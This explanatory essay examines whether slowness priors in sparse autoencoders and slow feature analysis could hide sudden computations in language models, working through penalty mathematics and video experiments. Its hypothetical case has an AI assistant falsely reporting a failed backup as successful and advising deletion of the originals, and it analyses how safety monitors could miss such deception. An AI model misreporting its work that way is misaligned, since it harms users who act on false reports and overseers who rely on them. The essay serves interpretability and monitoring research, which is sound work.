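# Can Slowness Priors in Interpretability Tools Hide Abrupt Safety-Relevant Computations?

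## How a tool that favours lasting features could miss a sudden one

In machine learning, a slowness prior is any training term or design choice that favours features whose values change little from one moment to the next. The idea comes from models of animal vision. Since 2025 researchers have been building it into some of the tools they use to look inside large language models. These tools are partly meant for safety, such as noticing when a model is deceiving its user or seeing how it comes to refuse a request. A model may make such a decision within a single word, and a tool that favours slow changes could then hide it.

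### Tokens, hidden states and features

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. For every token, each layer of the model produces a list of numbers called a hidden state. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google used in many interpretability experiments, each list has 2,304 numbers. The model uses these lists to choose its next token, so whatever it computes to produce a refusal or a lie has to leave some trace in them. The individual numbers are hard to interpret.

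A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few ingredients from a large learned set. The ingredients are called features and the whole set is the dictionary. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, give an equation for each half of the network. In lighter notation the two are:

$$a_t = \sigma(E x_t + b), \qquad \hat{x}_t = D a_t + c$$

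Here $x_t$ is the hidden state at token $t$. The encoder, on the left, multiplies $x_t$ by a matrix $E$, adds an offset $b$, and applies a function $\sigma$ that sets most of the results to zero. This gives $a_t$, which holds one activation per feature, measuring how strongly that feature is present at that token. The decoder, on the right, scales the direction of each active feature (a column of $D$) by its activation, then adds these directions and a second offset $c$ to get $\hat{x}_t$, a reconstruction of $x_t$.

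Training adjusts both matrices to reduce the reconstruction error, $\|x_t - \hat{x}_t\|^2$, averaged over millions of tokens. The features to be learned are not specified in advance. Sparsity, the rule that only a few features may be active at once, pushes the network towards readable ones. Early SAEs encouraged sparsity by penalising the total activation. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) instead kept the $k$ largest activations on each token and set the rest to zero. In a common variant, $k$ is an average over a batch of tokens, so the number of active features can vary. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) found one active feature on some tokens and more than 80 on others. Bhalla and colleagues use a dictionary of about 16,000 features and set the average to 20 active features per token, or roughly one in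 800.

Twenty features cannot fully reproduce a hidden state. On Gemma-2-2B, the standard SAE that Bhalla and colleagues trained has a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.76, so its reconstruction misses about a quarter of the variation in the hidden states. The missing part may be more than noise, as Gao and colleagues warn that an autoencoder with any reconstruction error may fail to model the features that matter most for behaviour.

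### Why researchers wanted slower features

The standard SAE objective scores each token separately. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) proved that this amounts to assuming that features at different tokens are independent, which is false for language. In a sentence explaining photosynthesis, an example from Bhalla and colleagues, "discussion of plant biology" applies to the whole sentence, while "plural noun" applies only to occasional words. They complain that ordinary SAEs return too many features of the second kind, such as one for the word "The" at the start of a sentence, when the analyst wanted to know the topic or the intent.

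In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) drew 1,000 features at random from a standard SAE and checked whether each one followed a stable concept that no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase or a punctuation mark, could account for. Only 17.2% passed, compared with 34.8% for a dictionary of the same size that learned from averages over spans of 32 to 512 tokens. One-word detectors are rare on a strict count, so failing this test does not make a feature one of them. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that features responding to one whole word and its variants made up 1.48% of a layer's dictionary in GPT-2 Small and 0.14% in the much larger Gemma-2-9B. Dropping the whole-word condition, which lets in word fragments, raises the GPT-2 figure to 17.2%.

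Some of the flicker in SAE features also seems to come from the tool itself. In video models, where frames take the place of successive tokens, the budget can select quite different features for two frames that look almost the same. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a correlation between consecutive frames of 0.435 in the raw representations and 0.277 after a standard SAE has encoded them. For language models, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) found in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* that after a feature activates, later hidden states stay aligned with its direction for a while, and for longer in real documents than in a shuffled mix of sentences from different ones. A standard SAE has no way to show this persistence.

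A safety analyst looking for falsehoods might prefer a tool that favours lasting features, because it can make them easier to find. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, trained a dictionary on the average hidden state of a whole conversational turn. In one of their test sentences, an assistant wrongly asserts that the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 is 95. The most active features of the turn-averaged dictionary included one for incorrect answers to digit puzzles. The most active features of an ordinary SAE covered digits and arithmetic, but none represented the answer being wrong. Der and colleagues picked the example by hand to show the contrast, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens.

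### A false answer that starts at one token

Suppose an AI assistant has read the log of last night's backup. Three folders copied correctly and the fourth failed halfway. Someone asks how it went, and the assistant writes: "The job started at 02:00. It copied the first three folders. The fourth finished without errors, so you can delete the originals."

The answer is true up to "fourth". The next word could have been "failed", but the model writes "finished", and from there on the answer is false and damaging to anyone who acts on it. A model computes each token while processing the one before, so whatever led it to choose "finished" was already present in the hidden states at "fourth".

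What happened inside the model could have taken either of two forms. The first is a computation active for only a token or two, which tips the choice at "fourth" and is gone by "without". The rest of the sentence doesn't require further dishonesty. A model that has just written "finished" may continue with "without errors" simply because the words fit.

The other possibility is a lasting state that begins abruptly. Something, perhaps a representation that the answer now departs from the log, switches on at "fourth" and stays on for the remaining nine words. The onset is as sudden as before, but a slowness prior favours this kind of lasting state.

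The text is identical in both cases, so only measurements inside the model can tell them apart. How much a slow dictionary misses depends on which case is more common. If deception is a lasting state, the dictionary might represent it well and lose at most the exact moment it began. A brief event leaves no later activity to represent, so the dictionary could miss it entirely. A model could also do both, with a short computation that makes the decision and a longer state that carries it out. A tool might then show the analyst only the longer state.

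### Missed, smeared, set aside

"Hidden" can mean three different things here, and they call for different remedies.

An event is *missed* when no feature in the dictionary represents it, so its trace in the hidden state ends up in the reconstruction error. Any SAE can miss a rare event, because training averages the error over all tokens. A pattern that occurs once in a hundred thousand tokens barely changes that average and may never get a feature. A slowness prior could make a feature for a brief event even less likely, because it adds a penalty for sudden changes in activation, and such a feature has to jump up and straight back down.

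An event is *smeared* when a feature represents it but the feature's activation is weakened and spread over time. The analyst sees a long, faint bump instead of a spike, and may mistake it for background or attribute it to the wrong word.

An event is *set aside* when the dictionary represents it sharply, but in a part that analysts do not read. This could happen with the dictionaries of Bhalla and colleagues, who apply their slowness term (a contrastive loss that pulls neighbouring tokens together) to 20% of the features and leave the other 80% free. The free features could represent a brief event. But Bhalla and colleagues also suggest that users who monitor for safety may care more about the meaning of the output than about its local detail, and they train the slow features to capture meaning. Anyone who follows that advice and reads only the slow features would miss the event.

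### Two ways to be slow

The risk of smearing depends on where the tool applies the slowness prior. A per-token encoder computes its features from the current hidden state alone. The prior shapes the encoder's weights during training but is not applied afterwards, so an activation can still go from zero to full strength between one token and the next. Slow feature analysis, the 2002 method from which much of this work descends, works this way. Escalante-B. and Wiskott (2012), in *Slow Feature Analysis*, point out that time matters only while the method is learning, and that afterwards it can process each sample independently.

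A temporal filter mixes values from earlier tokens into the current one. The simplest is a running average. With a ten-token window, a feature that has an activation of 5 at "fourth" and zero everywhere else averages 0.5 at "fourth" and at each of the next nine tokens, so it would never reach an alarm threshold of 1. If the feature instead switches on at "fourth" and stays at 5, the average climbs by 0.5 per token and reaches 5 only at "originals", after the advice to delete has already appeared. Escalante-B. and Wiskott describe both drawbacks more generally, writing that averaging delays the output and systematically removes fast information. *Slow Feature Analysis (SFA)*, a web page from Wiskott's institute, the Institut für Neuroinformatik in Bochum, calls this kind of filtering "a cheap but useless way of achieving slowness".

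The digit puzzle suggests that turn-averaged features can still be useful for language models, but they lose a measurable amount of detail. Der and colleagues asked a judge model to pick the right text from ten candidates using only a list of feature descriptions. The judge succeeded 95.0% of the time with features from an ordinary SAE, each ranked by its highest activation anywhere in the turn, and 73.9% of the time with turn-averaged features. But when the judge had to choose which list described the turn more completely, the turn-averaged features won 87.9% of their comparisons.

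Some designs combine a per-token encoder with a filter. In the persistent SAEs of Luo and colleagues, a per-token activation feeds a second quantity that carries over a share of its own previous value, and an analyst can read either one. A per-token encoder avoids the smearing that a filter causes, but it can still miss a sudden event entirely if training steers it towards functions of the hidden state that don't depend on whatever changes quickly.

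### What evidence would separate them

Any test has to start from cases in which the experimenter knows where the switch is, for instance because they planted it. The experimenter then trains a probe, a simple classifier, on the raw hidden states around that token. If the probe cannot detect the switch, the layer may not carry it in a readable form, in which case its absence from a dictionary is not a flaw in the dictionary.

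If the probe detects the event in the raw hidden states but a second probe cannot detect it in the activations of the full dictionary, the dictionary appears to have missed it. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, recommends this comparison for any known target, with the same information available to both probes. It also explains that one inactive feature proves very little, because a dictionary can split a concept across several features or let a more specialised feature absorb it. An analyst who sees no activity in the feature labelled "deception" may therefore be watching the wrong one. Running the probe on the reconstruction error would show whether the event was represented there instead.

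Detecting smearing requires a token-by-token record. The signs are a lower peak, a longer tail and a later onset than in the raw hidden states or, if the design has a filter, in the activation before it. A total over the whole answer would not reveal smearing, because the brief event in the example above adds up to 5 both before and after averaging. If an event has been set aside, a probe succeeds on the full dictionary but fails on the slow part alone.

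To show that the slowness prior was responsible for any of these results, the experimenter would have to run the same tests on a second dictionary, trained with the same data and budget but without the slowness term, because an ordinary SAE might miss the backup lie too. As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to make this comparison on planted flips into refusal or deception, so the evidence for or against slowness priors is indirect.

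## Slow feature analysis: what the objective penalises

Slow feature analysis (SFA) optimises little besides slowness, so we can calculate how heavily its objective penalises a feature for being brief, and how heavily for starting abruptly. In a dictionary with a slowness prior, the effect of the slowness term is hard to isolate because it competes with reconstruction and sparsity.

*Slow Feature Analysis: Unsupervised Learning of Invariances* (Wiskott and Sejnowski, 2002) introduced SFA as a way to learn from a changing signal without labels, and used it to build a simple model of the visual system. The signal from a single receptor in the eye changes with every small eye movement, but the objects in view usually change over seconds. A function of the receptor signals that changes as slowly as the objects do probably describes the objects.

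### The objective and its constraints

Let $x_t$ be the input at time $t$, which for a language model is the hidden state at token $t$. SFA looks for functions $g_1, g_2, \dots$ whose outputs $y_{j,t} = g_j(x_t)$ change as little as possible over time. It measures change by the delta value,

$$\Delta(y_j) = \big\langle (y_{j,t+1} - y_{j,t})^2 \big\rangle_t ,$$

where the angle brackets stand for an average over the whole training signal. Wiskott and Sejnowski wrote the objective with a time derivative. On sampled data the difference between successive samples takes its place, as in Berkes and Wiskott (2005), in *Slow feature analysis yields a rich repertoire of complex cell properties*. The outputs also have to satisfy three constraints:

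$$\langle y_j \rangle_t = 0, \qquad \langle y_j^2 \rangle_t = 1, \qquad \langle y_i\, y_j \rangle_t = 0 \ \text{ for } i < j .$$

Without the middle constraint, unit variance, the best output would be a constant, which never changes and carries no information. An output could also lower its delta value just by shrinking, since halving every value divides the squared changes by four. Decorrelation, on the right, stops the second function from being a copy of the first. It also orders the outputs, so that $y_1$ is the slowest possible output, $y_2$ is the slowest that is uncorrelated with $y_1$, and so on. The zero mean is a convenience that makes the variance equal to the mean square. Berkes and Wiskott point out that one can drop the unit-variance constraint and divide the mean squared change by the variance instead, which gives the same delta value.

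Multiplying out the square shows what the numbers mean. For an output with zero mean and unit variance,

$$\Delta = 2(1 - \rho),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between each value and the next. An output that hardly changes has a delta value near 0. White noise, in which each value is unrelated to the last, has a delta value of 2. An output that flips between +1 and −1 at every step reaches the maximum of 4.

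### How SFA finds slow functions

Suppose first that each output is a weighted sum of the input's components, $y_t = w^\top x_t$, and that the inputs have zero mean. The delta value is then

$$\Delta = \frac{w^\top A\, w}{w^\top B\, w}, \qquad A = \big\langle (x_{t+1}-x_t)(x_{t+1}-x_t)^\top \big\rangle_t, \qquad B = \big\langle x_t x_t^\top \big\rangle_t .$$

$B$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, and $A$ is the covariance matrix of their changes. The weights that minimise this ratio solve a generalised eigenvalue problem, $A w = \Delta B w$.

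Slow feature analysis first whitens the inputs, which means rotating and rescaling them until they have unit variance in every direction and no correlations. Any set of perpendicular unit directions then satisfies all three constraints. Next, the algorithm computes how the whitened signal changes from step to step and picks the directions in which it changes least. These are the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues, and each eigenvalue is the delta value of its output. This calculation is guaranteed to find the best solution within the chosen family of functions, whereas SAE training adjusts its weights in many small steps and has no such guarantee.

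Whitening also gives every direction the same variance, so SFA ranks directions only by how slowly they change, regardless of how large they were in the original hidden state. An SAE's objective, by contrast, favours large components of the hidden state, because representing them reduces the reconstruction error more.

Weighted sums of the inputs are often too limited to extract a slow signal. Wiskott's web page on the method illustrates this with a point that swings quickly back and forth along a parabola while the parabola itself drifts slowly up and down. The point's coordinates satisfy $x_2 = x_1^2 + s$, where $s$ is the slow drift. The point might be at (3, 9.5) and soon after at (−1, 1.5). Both coordinates have jumped, but $x_2 - x_1^2$ is 0.5 each time. No weighted sum of $x_1$ and $x_2$ can isolate $s$, so SFA first adds the products $x_1^2$, $x_1x_2$ and $x_2^2$ to the input. In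 this expanded space, $x_2 - x_1^2$ is a weighted sum, so the linear method finds it.

The expansion's output grows quickly with the number of inputs. Two inputs become five, but the 2,304 numbers in one of Gemma-2-2B's hidden states would become about 2.7 million, and each of the two matrices would have about seven trillion entries. Berkes and Wiskott reduced their inputs from 512 dimensions to 100 before expanding them. Linear SFA skips the expansion, so its matrices for these hidden states are only 2,304 by 2,304.

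Every function that SFA learns, including $x_2 - x_1^2$, depends only on the current input, so SFA can only select quantities that are already slow. Berkes and Wiskott point out that if the input has no slow causes, the outputs will be fast. In a language model, attention layers carry information forward from earlier tokens, so a function of the current hidden state can still respond to much earlier text. But that memory comes from the model, not from SFA, and the output can still change completely from one token to the next.

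Berkes and Wiskott made 250,000 video frames by sliding, turning and zooming a small window over 36 photographs, then applied SFA to pairs of successive frames. The slowest quadratic functions resembled complex cells, neurons in the visual cortex that respond to an edge at a particular angle wherever it lies within a small area. The functions were insensitive to the edge's exact position, which changed from frame to frame as the window moved. This insensitivity is the purpose of SFA in vision, but in a language model, the fast-changing detail it discards could be what a safety analyst is looking for.

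### The cost of being brief

Take a feature that is either off, with an activation of 0, or on, with an activation of 1. It is on for a fraction $p$ of all tokens, in unbroken runs with a mean length of $L$ tokens. In a text of $T$ tokens it is on for $pT$ of them, which makes $pT/L$ runs. Each run brings two changes of size 1, one at the start and one at the end, so the mean squared change is $2p/L$. The variance of the feature is $p(1-p)$. Dividing one by the other gives

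$$\Delta = \frac{2p/L}{p(1-p)} = \frac{2}{L(1-p)} .$$

The strength of the activation has no effect. A feature that is five times as strong has 25 times the squared change and 25 times the variance. Frequency hardly matters either, provided that the feature is rare. For a feature that is on for one token in a thousand, the delta values are:

| Mean length of a run | Delta value |
|---|---|
| 1 token | 2.00 |
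| 2 tokens | 1.00 |
| 10 tokens | 0.20 |
| 100 tokens | 0.02 |

A feature for isolated one-token events has nearly the same delta value as white noise. SFA's objective therefore penalises a feature that marks a momentary decision to deceive about as heavily as it penalises noise, however clearly the hidden state represents that decision.

All the runs in this calculation start and stop abruptly. The 100-token state goes from nothing to full strength within a single token, as the one-token event does, but its two changes are averaged over a hundred active tokens. Its delta value is as low as that of a smooth sine wave with a period of 44 tokens. In the failed backup example, a lasting state would be on for ten words, from "fourth" to "originals". If each word is one token, its delta value would be about 0.2, compared with 2 for a computation active only at "fourth". The objective therefore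 penalises short duration, and an abrupt onset adds little to the penalty if the state lasts.

Since $L$ is a mean, a feature can have a low delta value even if many of its activations are short. For example, a feature with 99 one-token runs and one 901-token run has a mean run length of ten tokens, and so a delta value of about 0.2. A slow feature can therefore still respond to brief events if it also responds to a long state, but the analyst would have to notice that most of its activations were momentary.

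Klampfl and Maass (2010), in *A Theoretical Basis for Emergent Pattern Discrimination in Neural Systems*, analysed a more general case, in which each input belongs to one of several classes and the signal switches between classes at random. For a feature that is exactly on or off, their formulas reduce to the one above. They also cover noise. Suppose that a share $s$ of a feature's variance comes from the on/off state and the rest is noise that is independent from token to token. Then

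$$\Delta = s\,\Delta_{\text{state}} + 2(1-s) .$$

If a 100-token state accounts for only half of its feature's variance, the delta value rises from 0.02 to 1.01, about the same as for a clean two-token event. A long-lasting state therefore counts as slow only if its signal is also steady. A representation of deception that stayed active for a whole paragraph but fluctuated at every word would not look slow.

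SFA can pick out steady states without labels. Klampfl and Maass proved that when the signal rarely switches class, the slowest direction in SFA is close to Fisher's linear discriminant, a standard classifier that needs labelled examples. In simulations with two equally common classes, SFA stayed reasonably close to the classifier until the chance of switching at each step approached one half, where the current class gives no information about the next. The slow output in these simulations was roughly a step function, with one level for each class and sudden jumps between them.

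So if a model represented deception as a lasting state, SFA could in principle find it without labels and show the token where it began. But deception would compete with every other lasting property of the text, such as its topic or language, many of which last longer. The proof also assumes that inputs within a class come in no particular order, which is not true of words. When Klampfl and Maass gave each class its own smooth sequences of inputs, they found that SFA may follow the smooth changes within the sequences instead of separating the classes.

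Klampfl and Maass also show how SFA can blur an event without averaging. In one simulation, a fixed sequence of ten inputs recurred 100 times among random ones. SFA produced the same smooth curve at each recurrence, because the ten inputs were distinct and the learned function could give them gradually changing values. Klampfl and Maass chose a setting in which SFA could overfit, to make the effect easy to see. Something similar might happen in a language model if the same phrases always surrounded a decision. A feature could start to rise several tokens before the decision, because the hidden states at those tokens were recognisable as leading up to it. The analyst would see a gradual bump, although each value came from a single hidden state.

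### Squared changes and the bell curve

A penalty on changes can also be read as an assumption about how likely changes of different sizes are. Turner and Sahani worked this out for SFA in *A maximum-likelihood interpretation for slow feature analysis* (2007). In their model, which Zafeiriou, Nicolaou and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Slow Features for Behaviour Analysis*, set out in full, each underlying quantity keeps a share $\rho$ of its previous value and receives a random nudge:

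$$y_t = \rho\, y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \varepsilon_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\ 1-\rho^2) .$$

The nudges are Gaussian with variance $1-\rho^2$, which keeps the variance of $y$ at 1. Each quantity has its own $\rho$, and the closer $\rho$ is to 1, the more slowly the quantity changes. The observed inputs are weighted sums of these quantities plus some observation noise. Turner and Sahani looked for the weights that make the observed data most probable. As the observation noise shrinks to zero, these weights give the same directions that linear SFA finds.

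The link between time steps makes this model SFA. *A Unified Framework for Probabilistic Component Analysis* (Nicolaou, Zafeiriou and Pantic, 2013) uses the same model of how the inputs arise and changes only which time steps depend on each other. The result is SFA when each step depends on the one before, and principal component analysis when every step is linked equally to every other. Principal component analysis looks for the directions of greatest variance and ignores the order of the data.

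The squared penalty follows from assuming that changes have a Gaussian distribution centred on zero. If the variance is $\sigma^2$, a change of size $d$ lowers the log-probability by $d^2/2\sigma^2$, so doubling the change quadruples the penalty. Under this assumption, many changes are small and practically none are large.

That is a poor description of a state that switches on suddenly. A Gaussian quantity with $\rho = 0.99$ has a delta value of 0.02, the same as the 100-token state in the table, but it drifts, typically changing by 0.14 per token. The 100-token state, after scaling to unit variance, stays constant for about 100,000 tokens on average, jumps by almost 32, and jumps back 100 tokens later. Under the Gaussian model, the probability of such a jump is around $e^{-25{,}000}$.

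This mismatch does not affect SFA itself, which uses only the average squared change, and that is the same for both. But it can affect methods that make estimates from the probability model. Zafeiriou and colleagues built a version that keeps the observation noise and uses a standard smoothing procedure to estimate each value from the inputs both before and after it. Such a procedure treats part of any sudden jump as noise and spreads the rest over the neighbouring time steps, so the method filters quantities over time as well as selecting slow ones.

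Slow feature analysis can preserve lasting states. Zafeiriou and colleagues extracted a slow feature from a video of about 45 frames in which someone pushes their lips forward, and it followed the movement from rest to its peak and back. But a facial movement takes many frames, so this example doesn't test whether a one-step event would survive. *Slow Feature Analysis as Variational Inference Objective* (Schüler and Wiskott, 2025) mentions a 2020 version of the model by Tsujimoto and Omori that allows for sudden shifts by including explicit change points.

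Schüler and Wiskott also derived an objective that looks much more like the training loss of a dictionary. They assume Gaussian steps, an encoder $g$ that uses only the current input, and a decoder of almost any kind. Training then maximises

$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(x_t \mid z_t)\big] \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_t \big\| g(x_t) - g(x_{t-1}) \big\|^2 ,$$

where $z_t$ is the encoder's output plus random noise of a fixed size. The first sum rewards accurate reconstruction and the second penalises squared change.

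Schüler and Wiskott argue that reconstruction replaces the constraints of SFA, because constant outputs could not reconstruct the input, and having fewer outputs than inputs leaves no room for redundant ones. The second reason does not carry over directly to sparse autoencoders, whose dictionaries usually have several times more features than the hidden state has dimensions, so sparsity has to limit redundancy instead.

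The slowness penalty also depends on the scale of the encoder's outputs. With an ordinary squared reconstruction error, the encoder could shrink all its outputs and the decoder could enlarge them again, which would reduce the penalty without making anything slower. The noise in $z_t$ prevents this because it would drown out very small outputs. A dictionary without such noise needs another safeguard, such as a fixed length for each decoder direction.

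The penalty in this objective is not divided by each feature's variance, so rare features incur only a small penalty. For an on/off feature with an activation of 1, the mean squared change is $2p/L$ per token. But the reconstruction error that the feature saves is also proportional to $p$, so the two should be compared per active token. The penalty per active token is $2/L$ before any weighting, which is 2 for one-token events and 0.02 for runs of 100, almost exactly the delta values in the table. A feature for a one-token event can still be worth having, but to justify its penalty it has to save a hundred times more reconstruction error per active token than a feature for a 100-token state.

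### A penalty that tolerates jumps

Squaring makes the largest difference when the same change could happen either suddenly or gradually. Going from 0 to 1 in one jump gives a squared penalty of 1, while ten steps of 0.1 give a total of $10 \times 0.01 = 0.1$. If the penalty is on the absolute size of each change instead, the total is 1 either way.

This qualifies the earlier result about abrupt onsets. If the 100-token state also took ten steps to rise and ten to fall, its delta value would drop from 0.02 to about 0.002. Both values are far below the value of 2 for a one-token event, so the abrupt state still counts as slow. But if both an abrupt and a gradual version of the same state are available, SFA will rank the gradual one first.

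In continuous time, the abrupt version would do much worse, because the penalty depends on the squared slope, which grows as a rise gets steeper, and is infinite for an instantaneous step. *Slow Feature Analysis: A Theoretical Analysis of Optimal Free Responses* (Wiskott, 2003) excludes such steps by assuming that outputs are continuous. It then shows that, if the input placed no limits on the output, the slowest possible output would be half a cosine wave stretched over the entire recording. In text, the penalty for a sudden change is limited only because tokens are discrete, so a jump of size 1 from one token to the next never adds a penalty of more than 1.

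Klindt, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding*, asked which kind of penalty fits real data. They note that almost all methods of this type are variants of SFA and use squared distances. Their alternative gives a change of size $d$ a probability proportional to $\exp(-\lambda |d|^{\alpha})$, where $\lambda$ sets the overall scale and the exponent $\alpha$ sets the shape. An exponent of 2 gives the Gaussian and a squared penalty. An exponent of 1 gives the Laplace distribution, with a sharper peak and heavier tails, and a penalty on absolute change. Below 1, a single jump becomes cheaper than a gradual change of the same total size:

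| Exponent $\alpha$ | One jump of 1 | Ten steps of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 3.2 |

Klindt and colleagues measured how the position and size of individual objects changed from one video frame to the next, using more than 300,000 transitions from YouTube videos and footage recorded by cars. Most changes were small and a few were very large. An exponent of about 0.5 fitted these changes best, far below the Gaussian's exponent of 2. For their own model, they chose an exponent of 1 because it simplified the mathematics. With an exponent of 2, the model was much worse at recovering the known factors behind the images, such as position and scale.

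They also proved that if the data follow their model with an exponent below 2, only the true factors fit it, apart from their order and signs. Squared penalties can't single out the true factors because rotating the axes leaves the penalty unchanged. Suppose that one factor changes by 1 while another stays still, giving a squared penalty of 1. Along axes turned by 45 degrees, both coordinates change by 0.71, and the squared penalty is still 1. The absolute penalty rises from 1 to 1.41, so it favours the original axes, where only one coordinate changes.

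Wiskott (2003) shows that when several SFA outputs have the same delta value, any rotation among them is an equally good solution. If deception and a change of writing style lasted equally long on average, SFA could return two mixtures of them instead of one feature for each.

These measurements concern objects in video, so they don't establish that a language model's hidden states change in the same way. A model that is usually stable but sometimes switches abruptly would at least be a natural candidate for a sparse-change prior (an exponent below 2). An exponent between 1 and 2 would weaken the preference for gradual onsets, an exponent of 1 would remove it, and an exponent below 1 would reverse it.

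Whether changing the exponent would also help a one-token event depends on how the tool sets the scale of its features. If each active feature has an activation of about 1, the change makes no difference, since 1 squared is 1. The penalty per active token remains 2 for a one-token event and 0.02 for a run of 100 tokens.

If the tool instead scales every feature to unit variance, as SFA does, an absolute penalty is much smaller for rare events than a squared one. The mean absolute change of the on/off feature is then $2\sqrt{p}\,/\,(L\sqrt{1-p})$. For one-token events that occur once per thousand tokens, this is 0.063, compared with 1.13 for Gaussian white noise. These events were indistinguishable from noise under the squared penalty, but now appear about 18 times slower. Their penalty is still 100 times that of a 100-token state active on the same share of tokens.

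## When slowness objectives learn the wrong thing

A feature can have a very low delta value and still be useless. Researchers have documented this mostly in vision, where a network learns from successive video frames rather than tokens. Most of their networks were not trained to reconstruct the input, so the experiments show the effect of preferring slow features when little else constrains what the network learns. A sparse autoencoder must reconstruct its input, which prevents some of these failures but not all.

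### Features that never change

The simplest failure is collapse. A constant is the slowest possible output, which is why SFA requires unit variance. The same problem affects joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), networks that learn how a scene changes over time. A JEPA has an encoder $g$, which turns each frame $x_t$ into a list of numbers called an encoding, and a predictor $f$, which predicts the next encoding from the current one. Training minimises

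$$\big\| f(g(x_t)) - g(x_{t+1}) \big\|^2 .$$

The encoder produces both the predictor's input and its target. It can therefore bring the prediction error to zero by giving every frame the same encoding, as Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026) point out in *Sensorimotor World Models*.

*MotionJEPA* (Karmann, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained such a network on a simulated game of Pong, with no guard against collapse, then used probes to predict the score and the positions of the ball and bats. On the paper's error scale, 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than always guessing the average. The probes had an average error of 1.06 on the trained encoder and 0.12 on an encoder with random weights, so training had destroyed information available at the start.

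One remedy is to penalise encodings that vary too little across a batch of examples. Another is a contrastive loss, which pulls related encodings together and pushes unrelated ones apart.

In a dictionary, the reconstruction term prevents total collapse, because constant features cannot reproduce hidden states that differ. But if the slowness term covers only some of the features, those could become inactive while the others do the reconstructing. An inactive feature never changes, so it satisfies a simple slowness penalty perfectly. These dictionaries therefore need a separate safeguard against collapse in their slow features, such as the contrastive loss that Bhalla and colleagues use.

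### Curves that fit the training data

SFA can also overfit. The half cosine wave that Wiskott (2003) derived for outputs that the input does not limit is the slowest of a whole series. For a recording of length $T$, these curves are

$$y_j(t) = \sqrt{2}\,\cos\!\left(\frac{j\pi t}{T}\right), \qquad j = 1, 2, \dots$$

The delta value of curve $j$ is $(j\pi/T)^2$. Over 1,000 tokens, the slowest curve has a delta value of about 0.00001, roughly 2,000 times lower than that of a state lasting 100 tokens. SFA will therefore select this curve over the real state whenever its functions are flexible enough to produce the curve.

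Even linear functions can be flexible enough if the sample is small. A weighted sum of 2,304 numbers can take any values on up to 2,304 tokens, as long as their hidden states are linearly independent. Running linear SFA on one short conversation with Gemma-2-2B could therefore produce half a cosine wave, regardless of what the conversation was about.

Wiskott compared the theory with a simulated visual system in which patterns crossed a one-dimensional retina one after another. The network overfitted when trained on three or four patterns but generalised fairly well with 20. Its slowest outputs still tended to rise and fall like half a sine wave as each pattern passed, instead of switching on and staying level.

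This failure probably matters little for dictionaries. Researchers train them on millions of tokens, and the encoder usually computes each feature from a single weighted sum. A curve unrelated to the text would also barely help reconstruct the hidden states.

### Several invariances at once

Wiskott and Sejnowski trained the same kind of network to recognise patterns regardless of position, size, rotation or contrast and, less successfully, illumination. The network could learn any one of these invariances from suitable training sequences, but it performed worse when it had to learn several at once. In *Learning Transformation Invariance from Global to Local*, Hocke and Martinetz report that a related group of methods achieves invariance to only one transformation when applied to the whole image. They achieved invariance to several by applying the slowness method to local regions instead.

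A general deception feature would also have to activate regardless of many things, including topic, language and exact wording. A standard SAE encoder is too simple to create much of this invariance, so the language model must already represent deception similarly across all these cases. The reconstruction objective doesn't ensure that the SAE learns a general feature, since separate features for each kind of deception could reconstruct the hidden states just as well, and the analyst would then have to find all of them.

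### A fixed background and a moving dot

The failure most relevant to sudden decisions occurs when a slowness objective learns a lasting part of the input instead of a changing one. Wiskott's theory predicts a mild version, in which the first SFA outputs represent the patterns that stay in view longest. The effect did not appear in the simulations, but the patterns' durations ranged only from 70 to 85 time steps.

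Sobal and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*, found a much stronger version of this effect in JEPAs. They made videos, each with 17 small frames, of a dot moving around a square. The predictor also received the dot's movements as input, which gave it enough information to work out where the dot would go. They added a background of random noise or a photograph, which either changed with every frame or stayed fixed throughout each video and differed only between videos.

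They trained the networks on a million videos, using either a variance requirement or a contrastive loss to prevent collapse. They then tested whether a linear probe could recover the dot's position. The JEPAs performed well when the background changed with every frame, but failed when it was fixed. Trying 100 random training configurations for each type and level of noise didn't help. A network that learned by reconstructing the frames performed well with both kinds of background, at least until the noise was more than 1.5 times as bright as the dot.

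Sobal and colleagues attribute the failure to a simple solution that the objective allows, in which the encoder copies some of the background noise and ignores the dot. The copied values stay the same throughout a video, so the predictor can predict them perfectly by repeating its input. They also differ between videos, which satisfies the variance requirement. The whole loss is then zero, although the encoding contains nothing about the dot.

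In a second experiment, each video contained three dots in separate colour channels. One moved according to known actions, one moved unpredictably, and one stayed still. The table gives the typical error in locating the first and last of these, as a fraction of the square's width:

| Training method | Dot moved by known actions | Stationary dot |
|---|---|---|
| JEPA with variance requirement | 0.277 | 0.066 |
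| JEPA with contrastive loss | 0.193 | 0.025 |
| Reconstruction | 0.021 | 0.026 |
| Inverse dynamics | 0.035 | 0.272 |
| Random weights, no training | 0.235 | 0.265 |
| Always guessing the centre | 0.304 | 0.289 |

The JEPA with a variance requirement located the moving dot less accurately than an untrained network did. Inverse dynamics, which trains a network so that the action between two successive frames can be predicted from their encodings, had the opposite bias and did not preserve the stationary dot. Only reconstruction preserved both dots.

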